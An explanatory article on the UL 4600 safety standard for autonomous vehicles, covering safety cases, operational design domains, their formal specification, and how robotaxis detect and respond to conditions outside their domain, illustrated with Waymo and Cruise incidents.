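# UL 4600: operational design domains, safety performance indicators, and what a similar regime for general AI would need

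## Safety cases and the UL 4600 standard

UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that move and act without human supervision, mainly driverless cars and trucks. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit American standards organisation, published the first edition in April 2020, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical drafting. The standard specifies what a company must cover when it argues that its vehicle is safe, whereas many safety standards specify features a product must have or tests it must pass. The company can choose its own sensors, computers and software, but it must explain, with evidence, why the resulting vehicle is acceptably safe, and keep that argument up to date for as long as the vehicle is in use.

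The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which the developer designed the vehicle to function. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety argument, so that data from the road can show the claim to be false. Both suit a machine that does one job in conditions someone can describe. A large language model is offered for writing, programming, medical questions and much else, and has no such set of conditions, so applying the regime to general AI requires more than changing its wording.

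### What a safety case is

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which it defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this definition to the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. A safety case consists of claims, which are true-or-false statements; arguments, which give reasons for believing the claims; and evidence, such as tests, analyses and simulations. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting the standard to mine-safety specialists, expressed these as three questions: What does "safe" mean? Why do we think the system is safe? Where is the data?

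Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, gives a small example. The top claim is that the vehicle avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. The argument depends on three sub-claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Koopman doesn't specify that evidence, so the types in brackets are only illustrations.

- The vehicle avoids pedestrians.
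  - It detects pedestrians (detection rates on recorded street scenes).
  - It manoeuvres around the pedestrians it has detected (simulated encounters, trials on a closed track).
  - It stops if it cannot manoeuvre around them (braking tests on wet and dry roads).

Laying out the argument this way shows where it is weak. A vehicle with no room to steer around a pedestrian can still satisfy the top claim by stopping. But detection has no fallback, because a vehicle that misses the pedestrian altogether will neither steer nor brake, however good the braking tests are.

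Evidence can also look good without supporting its claim. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vehicle trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing. It might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. If the test scenes came from the same source as the training scenes, the measured detection rate could be excellent even though the claim would fail at roadworks where people wear yellow.

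### Why driverless vehicles needed a new standard

Older safety practice also tied safety to stated conditions, but it often relied on a human operator's judgment to keep the machine within them. Koopman and Widen mention the pilot, who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. A car driver does similar work when turning back from a flooded road or pulling over for an ambulance. Without a driver, these jobs fall to the vehicle by default. It has to refuse a trip that would take it outside its conditions, and it has to respond reasonably safely when conditions change mid-trip. UL's *Intent and key principles*, an overview of the standard, adds a related reason for new rules, which is that no operator is available to act when a fault occurs.

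Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco counted at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department's count later reached 74. Often the robotaxi had made no dangerous movement, but had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely and was blocking the way. Nobody definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but blocking a fire engine endangers whoever is waiting for it, and a definition of safety based on crashes does not obviously cover that risk.

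Two international standards already addressed part of vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning failures and departures from the design intent, and implicitly assumes that a vehicle that works exactly as designed will be safe. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are still inadequate, because the requirements were incomplete or the technology has limits (for example, not every radar pulse produces a return). UL 4600 provides the framework for the overall safety argument. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same division between the standards. A company may use its work under the two ISO standards to support its safety case, but UL 4600 does not require it to use either.

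The standards also differ in how much a developer is expected to know at release. ISO 21448 allows for later improvement, but it assumes that the developer can find and deal with enough dangerous scenarios beforehand to reduce the risk to a reasonable level. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible. Road hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning there may be a very large number of them, each so rare that testing is unlikely to find it. A substantial part of the total risk could then remain after release. UL 4600 allows for the first judgment of safety to be quite uncertain, which is why it requires SPIs and feedback from the field.

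In practice, car makers working to ISO 26262 tend to assess hazards one at a time and consider the vehicle safe once no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 addresses overall risk and highly recommends adding up the risk from all hazards. A vehicle with fifty hazards that each fall just inside the limit could pass under the first approach but fail under the second. UL 4600 also counts more things as losses, including damage to property and the environment and injury to animals.

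The newer ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), overlaps with UL 4600 more closely. It gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of driving systems at levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, and at level 4 nobody needs to take over while the car is within its stated conditions. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) treats the two documents as complementary, with UL 4600 supplying the structure of claims for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it, and ISO/TS 5083 concentrating on design, verification and validation. ISO moved its document to the "to be revised" stage in December 2025, eight months after publication, so it may soon change.

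### From the first draft to the third edition

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke about the state of autonomous vehicles at a UL event. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to conversations Wagner had afterwards with Deborah Prince, a standards manager at Underwriters Laboratories. Edge Case Research, where Koopman was then chief technology officer, developed the standard with Underwriters Laboratories.

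A draft of UL 4600 was ready by March 2019, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). The voting version, dated 13 December 2019, is free to read for personal use. The vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition, according to the record for Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019). A panel of 31 experts from vehicle developers, insurers, universities, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation, among others, worked through hundreds of comments before approving the text. The first edition came out on 1 April 2020.

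The second edition, published on 15 March 2022, reworked the requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking, and gave the independent assessor a larger role. Trucks were meant to have their own standard, UL 4600-2, but the panel members decided that automated trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The third edition, published on 17 March 2023, brought trucks into the main standard. It also extended the requirements for what happens after a crash, such as the hazard to rescuers when parts of a damaged vehicle switch on by themselves.

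The American National Standards Institute's store lists the third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the current one, and there is no sign of a public proposal for a fourth. The gap is longer than the drafters expected. Koopman predicted a new version every year or two in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021.

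### How the standard works

"We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology when the first edition appeared. The document runs to almost 300 pages, mostly clauses and prompt elements. Each clause states a requirement, and the prompt elements under it are topics that the safety case must consider, graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Some entries instead mark pitfalls, which are known ways of going wrong. The topics range from ordinary situations to unlikely ones, and include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt.

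Koopman thinks the length misleads some readers. A company has to address only the topics that matter for its vehicle, and the lists are there to keep it from overlooking one. In the scope text of the third edition, UL (2023) calls the lists non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever else is relevant to their own vehicle and ODD. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), presents a general framework with light road vehicles as its worked example. It notes that many of the prompts will apply to other autonomous systems but does not try to separate those from the prompts that concern only road vehicles, so anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere has to separate them.

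A developer who leaves a topic out must still justify doing so, and the scope text gives snow as an example. If the ODD excludes snow, the vehicle might still meet unforecast snow halfway through a trip, so the safety case must still cover it. The developer has to argue that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. Because stopping in a lane is itself risky, the developer must also show, with evidence, that snow is so rare where the vehicle is deployed that the occasional stop adds only an acceptable amount of risk. The argument therefore depends on the local weather, which the developer does not control and which may change.

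The scope text of UL 4600 uses the term "item" rather than "vehicle". The item is everything under assessment, meaning the vehicle together with the infrastructure, services and support processes on which its safety relies. A route planner that runs in a data centre and takes part in controlling the vehicle is therefore part of the item. For trucks that travel in a platoon, the developer may treat either each truck or the whole platoon as an item, provided that this does not make any single truck less safe. The broad definition prevents a company from proving its vehicle safe by assuming that someone else's map or data link never fails.

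Conformance requires two assessments. In the self-assessment, the development team creates and checks its own safety case. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, then examines it. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable, while the developer's own experts judged the engineering. Koopman (2022), in *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2*, explains that the second edition also requires the assessor to examine the case's technical substance. This matters because a safety case can be complete and cite a document for every claim even when the documents do not support the claims.

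### What the standard leaves out

UL 4600 defines no performance or pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk, as Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated when it announced the first edition. The standard also does not cover the ethics of releasing a product or of how the product behaves. It treats a product as safe when the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable as the safety case defines it, which gives the developer considerable latitude. Two companies could both conform even if their vehicles crash at very different rates. The third edition's scope describes the requirements as necessary, but possibly not sufficient, for an acceptably complete safety case.

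The other large omission is the effectiveness of human supervision. The standard covers operation without a supervisor, so a developer who relies on a safety driver or a remote operator has to justify that reliance by other means. UL gives the example of a car designed to hand control to a qualified driver after ten seconds' warning. UL 4600 covers the failure if the car gives less warning than that, or if a design fault disables the driver's brake pedal. It does not cover whether ten seconds is enough for a person to take over safely. Under the third edition, a developer therefore cannot take credit in the safety case for an alert human who catches driving mistakes.

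UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so conformance is only as good as the argument behind it. A safety case that covers every topic can still be wrong, either because the surroundings differ from what the developer assumed or because a claim is false even where the assumptions hold. The ODD records the assumptions about the surroundings. SPIs test the claims against what happens on the road, including any claim that those assumptions are true.

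## Writing down the operating environment

J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". Later documents usually quote this definition. The conditions can include, among other things, limits on the surroundings, place and time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. ISO and SAE jointly publish an equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is now at the "to be revised" stage, so its wording may change.

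Under this definition, an ODD belongs to a feature, not to a whole vehicle. One car might have a level 3 feature for heavy freeway traffic and a level 4 feature for a geo-fenced city centre (an area inside a boundary drawn on a map), each with its own ODD. A level 5 feature, which can drive anywhere, has an unlimited ODD.

An ODD also records the conditions the developer designed for, so a vehicle may get through a snowstorm even though snow is not part of its ODD. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a complete ODD by testing the vehicle, according to a best-practice document on describing ODDs from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose members included Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. AVSC (2020) concludes that the manufacturer has to write the description.

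The limits come partly from sensing and partly from driving. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, gives the examples of low, bright sun, which degrades a camera's view, and ice, which lengthens stopping distances. Both effects depend on the vehicle's equipment, so two vehicles on the same street can have different ODDs.

### Two ways of listing the conditions

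The international standard for describing an ODD is ISO 34503, or ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It sorts conditions into a hierarchy with three branches at the top:

- Scenery elements stay in one place. They include roads, junctions, signs, lane markings, and zones such as ports and school areas.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, light and data connections.
- Dynamic elements move. They include other traffic and the vehicle itself.

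A traffic light counts as scenery because its position is fixed, even though its colour changes. So does a bridge that opens for ships.

Each branch divides further, and a developer who chooses a broad heading includes everything under it. An ODD that lists rain without qualification includes cloudbursts, so a developer whose vehicle can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, has to specify that figure. Everything inside a listed zone also belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it. Every attribute needs an objective measurement, and the limits can include durations, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

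AVSC recommends starting from a map rather than from classes of road, because traffic engineers apply labels such as "minor arterial" inconsistently, while a named street has a definite width, slope and set of junctions. The developer first identifies the streets the service will use, records their features and local weather, tests the vehicle there to find what it should avoid, and then writes a description of what is permitted and what is not. However, the developer must repeat this work for each new area.

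The AVSC document also has a lexicon that defines everyday words with numbers. Light rain falls at up to 2.5 mm an hour, which matches ISO's figure, and heavy rain at more than 7.6 mm. Fog of severity 5, the worst grade, cuts visibility to 61 metres or less. A worked example describes a service in central Detroit that runs in daylight, at up to 35 miles an hour (56 km/h), in lanes at least 12 feet (3.7 metres) wide. Light rain and light snow are inside the ODD, while mist and fog of severity 5 are outside it.

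In that example, fog of severity 4, with visibility between 61 and 244 metres, appears in neither column, although it is much thicker than the mist that the table excludes. A reader would probably guess that the service stops in such fog, but a computer could not infer that from the table.

AVSC tolerates looser wording than ISO, perhaps because their documents serve somewhat different purposes. AVSC wants customers, road authorities and the public to form reasonable expectations of a service. In its lexicon, "moderate rain" roughly describes how much the rain obstructs the sensors, and the vehicle need not measure rainfall. ISO expects the vehicle or a dispatcher to compare current conditions with the ODD, and testers to try scenarios inside, across and beyond its boundary.

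Companies' public descriptions tend to resemble AVSC's. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions its robotaxis can handle, with snowier weather still to be added. This gives a rider a fair idea of the service, but a tester would need numbers, since "fog" in AVSC's lexicon covers any visibility from just under a kilometre down to zero.

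### Limits that depend on each other

A list of separate limits can permit dangerous combinations. ISO 34503 gives the example of a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. An ODD that listed speeds up to 70 km/h and rain as separate entries would allow the vehicle to drive at 70 km/h in the rain.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose a vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows at 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, its stopping distance is 0.5*v* + *v*²/2*a*. From 70 km/h, it needs about 37 metres to stop on the dry road and 57 metres on the wet one. To stop within 37 metres on the wet road, it could travel at no more than about 55 km/h. A limit of 40 km/h would leave some margin for other effects of rain, such as sensors detecting objects later.

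The calculation also shows that the developer has to choose the right attribute. Braking distance depends on whether the road is wet, and a road stays wet after the rain stops. A rule based only on rainfall would let the vehicle speed up again as soon as a shower ended.

### The ODD as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts these ideas into mathematical form. The treatment begins with attributes A₁ to Aₙ, which have the sets of possible values D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain (OD) contains every combination of those values:

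OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An operational domain with two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is present (true or false), has 3 × 2 = 6 elements. One element is a rural road with a pedestrian present.

Next, the developer writes a specification. Each statement in it compares one attribute with a value, and the developer combines statements using "and" and "not". The ODD is the part of the operational domain for which the specification is true:

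ODD = { *x* ∈ OD : Spec(*x*) is true }

If the specification is "the road type is motorway and no pedestrian is present", only one of the six combinations remains. Shakeri's full example adds a third statement, that the speed is below 60 km/h. Speed can take infinitely many values, so the ODD becomes an infinite set, but three short statements still define it. Shakeri therefore distinguishes the ODD from the ODD specification, terms that engineers often use interchangeably. Shakeri also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" for lists like ISO's, because such a list describes the whole operational domain and only a particular vehicle has an ODD.

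The developer can write the rule about wet roads as "not (the road is wet and the speed is above 40 km/h)", which excludes only the dangerous combination. Shakeri lists conditional statements among the extensions still to be made, but this rule requires only "and" and "not". A limit on duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain, does require an extension, because the specification applies to a single moment.

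Shakeri and ISO both call the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain (COD), which is one element of the operational domain. The vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when Spec(COD) is true. In practice the vehicle has only sensor measurements of the COD, and Shakeri leaves measurement error as an open problem. AVSC handles this error by building a margin into the limits. If a rain sensor can read 20% too low, a reading of 2.0 mm an hour may mean that 2.5 mm is falling, so a service with a limit of 2.5 mm an hour has to treat 2.0 as the highest acceptable reading.

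ISO 34503 also defines the target operational domain (TOD), which is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will operate, as opposed to the conditions it is designed to handle (the ODD). The standard is inconsistent about which is normally larger. One passage says the TOD often extends beyond the ODD, while another expects the ODD to include the whole TOD. The second is best read as a goal, since ISO 34503 also states that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur in the TOD. Conditions the ODD does not cover need some other protection, such as a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

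The formal treatment helps to separate two ways in which the vehicle can meet conditions that its designers did not plan for. If the ODD excludes snow and snow falls, the specification becomes false, and a vehicle that can detect snow has a reason to respond. Smoke is different if the specification has no attribute for it. Shakeri adopts what the paper calls a permissive assumption, which allows any value for an attribute that the specification omits. A vehicle in thick smoke would then count as inside its ODD, and checking the specification would not reveal a problem because the check covers only the listed attributes.

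### Why the list is never complete

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors the two had come across in autonomous vehicle projects, so that other developers would not overlook them. US government guidance from 2017 had named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik found that these other constraints could be extensive and were hard to list without a lot of experience.

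Their ODD factors fall into eight groups:

- terrain, such as slope and grip
- weather and other environmental conditions, including glare and electromagnetic interference
- infrastructure
- traffic laws and social customs, including how drivers signal to each other informally
- differences between regions, such as blue stop signs
- communications
- how detailed and up to date the maps are
- how often rare things occur, such as toll booths and police stops

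The ODD is only one of four axes in their scheme, alongside objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults. Validation has to deal with combinations across all four, such as a child running out onto a wet road while the vehicle is turning left with mud on a sensor. The developer must either exclude each combination from the vehicle's intended operation or make sure the vehicle can handle it.

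Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete". They compiled it from experience, so it can't include factors that nobody has noticed. Some combinations of factors may also be dangerous even though the developer has dealt with each factor separately. Twenty factors with three values each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Checking factors two at a time reduces this to 1,710 pairs of values, but misses any danger that arises only when three factors combine.

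Koopman and Fratrik warn developers against dismissing the odd cases as too unlikely to matter, because a large fleet meets unlikely conditions often. If a single car would meet some condition once in 50 years, a fleet of 4,000 will meet it about 80 times a year.

Hawkins compares their list with one from the US road safety agency, based on more than 50 sources, and one from a laboratory at the University of Waterloo. The three lists overlap substantially, which Hawkins finds reassuring, but none is guaranteed to be complete. A very detailed ODD can also become too large to work with, so Hawkins suggests starting with broad categories and adding detail only where it affects the vehicle. If road experience shows that a camera performs poorly in certain light, the developer can describe light more finely without adding detail about cloud cover.

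### Leaving something out

A narrower ODD shortens the list of things the vehicle has to handle. UL 4600 allows developers to narrow the ODD, but its scope text states that "structure is not assumed to be present by default", where structure means things like lane markings, mapped roads and normal traffic patterns. A developer whose vehicle needs such structure has to explicitly rule out places without it in the safety case.

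UL illustrates this with the first car sent into an open field used for overflow parking. The field has no markings and nobody directing cars, and it contains cows, hay bales and patches too soft to drive on. If the ODD allows such a place, the safety case must cover it. Another example is a fire scene with hoses across the road, a crowd in the street, and injured people calling for robotaxis to take them to hospital.

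Under UL 4600, as under Shakeri's permissive assumption, whatever the developer leaves unmentioned counts as included. An omission in Shakeri's formal model widens the conditions in which the vehicle may drive, and under UL 4600 it also widens what the developer has to argue.

A developer who excludes a condition from the ODD, such as snow, must still argue that the exclusion "does not itself result in unacceptable" risk, because the vehicle may encounter that condition anyway.

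UL's other example concerns unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer excludes them and argues that the map and the geo-fence will keep vehicles away. This argument is fairly easy to support for an established farm track. But the exclusion also has to cover roads that workers are resurfacing, which may have no markings for a while and still carry traffic. The map still shows such a road as paved and marked, so the developer must also argue that it will identify these roads quickly.

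The example does not define "quickly", so the developer has to. That takes evidence on how soon the company hears about a work zone, how soon the change reaches every vehicle, and how many vehicles pass through in the meantime. In AVSC's Detroit example, the operator coordinates with the local transportation department and removes work zones from the network as needed. The exclusion then depends on the department knowing about every work zone and reporting it on time.

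Recent recalls show that this is a practical problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its vehicles drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The company also paused its freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026). By the time Waymo issued another recall in November, over closed freeway lanes, California had banned it from state freeways (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026). A freeway can be open to robotaxis while some of its lanes are closed for the night, and a list of permitted roads does not show those closures.

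### An ODD for a city taxi service

An invented driverless taxi service in the centre of a medium-sized city shows how these pieces fit together. Its ODD has eight attributes. The numbers are for illustration, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

| Attribute | Limit | How the service establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Streets | Paved, marked streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, inside a boundary enclosing 25 km² | Map |
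| Roadworks | No stretch longer than 20 m without lane markings | Map, updated within 15 minutes of a report, and live sensing |
| Rain | Up to 2.5 mm an hour | Live sensing |
| Taxi's speed | Up to 50 km/h on dry roads and 30 km/h on wet roads | Live sensing |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Live sensing |
| Road surface | At least 3 °C, with no snow or ice | Live sensing |
| Vehicles ahead | Brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Assumption about behaviour |
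| Pedestrians | Step into the road at no more than 3 m/s | Assumption about behaviour |

The operator can check the map before a taxi sets off, but the map goes out of date, so detecting roadworks also requires live sensing. If a taxi uses a certain street every five minutes, about three will reach new roadworks in the 15 minutes between the report and the map update. If the report is late, more will arrive before it. All these taxis have to recognise the missing markings themselves.

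The taxi can check the weather, the road surface and its own speed during a trip, within the accuracy of its sensors. The speed limit has to be a combined rule, "not (the road is wet and the speed is above 30 km/h)". The taxi must therefore be able to tell a wet road from a dry one, and a rain gauge alone would not be enough for that.

The taxi's driving also depends on the last two limits, which are harder to check because neither a map nor a sensor can confirm in advance what someone else will do. Suppose the taxi follows a car at 50 km/h on a dry road, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the taxi needs a gap of about 8.7 metres to avoid hitting it. If that car can brake at 10 m/s², the taxi needs 11.1 metres. With the smaller gap, the taxi would then crash even if its sensors were perfect and every other condition were within its limits.

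Not everyone would put these two rows in an ODD. AVSC lists the types of road user but leaves their behaviour to the safety case, whereas Koopman and Fratrik include social customs and expectations about other road users among their ODD factors. The choice makes little difference to the developer's workload under UL 4600, because the standard covers the acts and omissions of pedestrians and other road users either way. Listing them with the other limits usefully puts a number on the assumption, which data from the road can later contradict.

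The table also has no row for darkness. If anything the table omits is allowed, the taxis can run all night, and the safety case has to cover night driving, including on streets where the lamps have failed. The developer could add a daylight limit, which needs only a clock and a list of sunset times, but would then have to argue that a taxi caught in traffic at sunset with a passenger on board is still acceptably safe.

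## Detecting and handling departures from the domain

An ODD departure occurs whenever a vehicle is in conditions outside its ODD, whether through an error or because the conditions changed. For example, if the city taxi service had a daylight limit, a taxi caught in traffic at sunset would leave its ODD without moving. Koopman and Widen point out that a vehicle without a driver has to enforce its own limits by refusing unsuitable trips, detecting when conditions change, and then reaching an acceptably safe state.

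### Refusing, noticing and responding

Refusing a trip is the easiest of these jobs, because the vehicle is usually parked with nobody on board. The operator compares the route and the forecast with the ODD. If the limit is 2.5 mm of rain an hour and the forecast is for 4 mm, the operator refuses the trip. Forecasts are uncertain, so the operator must also decide how cautious to be. A service that refuses trips once the chance of heavy rain reaches 5% will turn customers away on many dry days, while one that waits for 50% will more often have taxis on the road when the rain arrives.

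Noticing a departure during a trip is harder. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains what a developer has to show, using the term "operational domain model" for roughly what UL 4600 calls an ODD. No vehicle can recognise the boundary perfectly, so it has to use an approximation. For instance, a car may have no instrument for measuring rainfall but have a sensor that controls the wipers. The developer can treat the fastest wiper setting as the boundary, provided that the wipers reach it before the rain reaches the ODD's limit.

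Some boundaries are also blurred. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops during heavy rain, the rain turns to sleet and then snow, and the robot cannot detect when it has left its ODD. The taxi service's limit of 3 °C for the road surface reduces this problem, because a temperature reading requires no judgment about what counts as snow.

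The guidance lists three ways in which recognition can go wrong:

- The vehicle recognises the boundary too early or too late.
- It raises a false alarm or misses the boundary altogether.
- It holds on to its conclusion for too short or too long a time.

The last of these matters in patchy fog. If visibility wavers around the taxi's limit of 150 metres, the taxi could switch between driving and stopping every few seconds. A developer might therefore have the taxi respond as soon as visibility falls below 150 metres, but resume normal driving only after visibility has stayed above 180 metres for five minutes.

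The vehicle's next step should depend on whether it can get back inside its ODD. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise again. A car that meets weather outside its ODD can't change the weather, but it can slow down, leave the road at the next safe place, pull over, or stop in its lane. Some vehicles can also hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can need around 35 seconds to steady the steering, and a car at 100 km/h covers almost a kilometre in that time. A driverless taxi may have nobody on board who could take over.

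A vehicle can detect a departure from its domain and still respond badly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, though nobody was hurt.

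As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. This narrowed the permitted operating conditions so that the operator would refuse more trips and the cars would have to respond to fewer floods. The remedy works only as well as the operator can predict where water will collect. In November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

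### Departures that nobody described

Even if a sudden downpour comes on a day with a sunny forecast, the vehicle's designers have already planned for heavy rain by setting a limit on it, fitting a sensor and choosing a response. A novel object, however, leaves the vehicle formally inside its ODD, as smoke does when the specification has no attribute for it.

The vehicle's perception system may not reveal the problem either. Developers train such a system on labelled examples, adjusting it until its answers match the labels, so it learns whichever visual features help with those examples. This may explain how Koopman and Widen's yellow-clothing example could arise. If the training images contain many yellow signs and machines but few people in yellow, the system can do well in training by treating yellow as evidence that something is not a person.

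At roadworks, the system might confidently label a worker in yellow as equipment. A typical classifier's confidence score compares the categories it was trained on and does not measure how closely the scene resembles the training data, so a high score does not prove that the scene is familiar. Koopman and Widen describe the general difficulty as recognising that something relevant to safety is present when training never captured it as a feature.

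A vehicle can also recognise an object without understanding what it means. In Koopman and Widen's example, a vehicle might correctly identify yellow tape around an emergency scene as thin plastic that it can drive through without damage, whereas a person would understand that the tape means "keep out". Koopman and Widen report that robotaxis have dragged emergency tape and fallen power lines along a street, and that another robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

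One partial defence is to have the vehicle brake for any solid object in its path, whatever category the perception system assigns to it. This would protect a worker standing in front of the vehicle, but it would not make the vehicle respond to a worker signalling it to stop from the roadside. The rule would also cause unnecessary stops, for example when a cardboard box blows across the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones that spring. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better perception would address the first cause, but the second requires changing how the vehicle weighs one danger against another.

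### The snow example in numbers

In UL's snow example, the developer has to show that in-lane stops in unforecast snow add only an acceptable amount of risk. That risk is how often such snow falls during a trip multiplied by how often a stop leads to a crash.

Suppose that unforecast snow falls on 1 trip in 10,000, that the vehicle always responds by stopping in its lane, and that 1 in 1,000 of these stops leads to a crash. These figures are invented, but they show the form of the argument:

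1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The exclusion then adds one crash per 10 million trips. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would average one such crash every three years or slightly less. The developer would have to argue that this rate is acceptable.

The operator needs different data to test each of the two factors. The first factor depends on the local climate and the quality of the forecasts. The operator can test it by counting the trips on which snow fell, and by comparing vehicle logs with weather station records to find snow that the vehicles failed to detect. If snow turns out to fall on 1 trip in 1,000, the added risk rises to one crash in a million trips, even though the vehicle performs as expected.

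The second factor depends on the traffic, where the vehicle stops and how well other drivers can see it. To test it, the operator has to record what happens after each stop. Including in-lane stops made for other reasons provides more data but could make the second factor look too small, because a stop on a dry street at noon may be much safer than one in snow, when the drivers behind need more distance to brake.

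A count of crashes per trip tests only the product of how often unforecast snow occurs and how likely each resulting stop is to cause a crash. If snow were ten times as common as the developer assumed, and each stop a tenth as likely to cause a crash, the count would match the prediction although both assumptions were wrong. The developer might then use the assumed snow frequency in another city, where stops are more dangerous, and badly underestimate the risk.

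The calculation also assumes that the vehicle always detects the snow. Suppose it misses the snow on 1 snowy trip in 50 and drives on, with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing each time. That adds one crash per 50 million trips, which raises the original figure by a fifth. Logs of successful stops would not show this risk, because the vehicle never stopped on those trips.

Snow also affects many vehicles at once. At 10,000 trips a day, the assumed rate implies 365 snowy trips a year, and most of them could fall on one or two afternoons. A crash rate based on isolated stops might not apply when dozens of taxis are stopped in traffic lanes in the same district. The calculation also leaves out the harm they would cause by blocking other traffic.

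### When stopping causes harm

Koopman and Widen report several mass strandings, in which many robotaxis stopped and could not continue. One in San Francisco in August 2023 drew particular attention. It followed a loss of communications, which reports attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or power to traffic signals. Vehicles that stop when they lose their connection would then stop all over the city, just as emergency crews needed the roads.

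The San Francisco reports of interference with emergency crews, first 55 and later 74, show that the problem can occur without a disaster. The consequences included delays and distraction for people who should have been dealing with the emergency. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with a very large number of emergency calls. A citywide average would hide that concentration.

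The snow calculation can include this harm. If 1 in 200 snow stops delayed an emergency vehicle, again an invented figure, such delays would occur once in every 2 million trips, five times as often as a crash. Some of these delays would do no lasting damage, but a safety case based only on crashes would leave them all out.

Pulling over can also be dangerous. In 2023 another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian before stopping. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to portray this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that a vehicle should not move after hitting someone until it has established where that person is.

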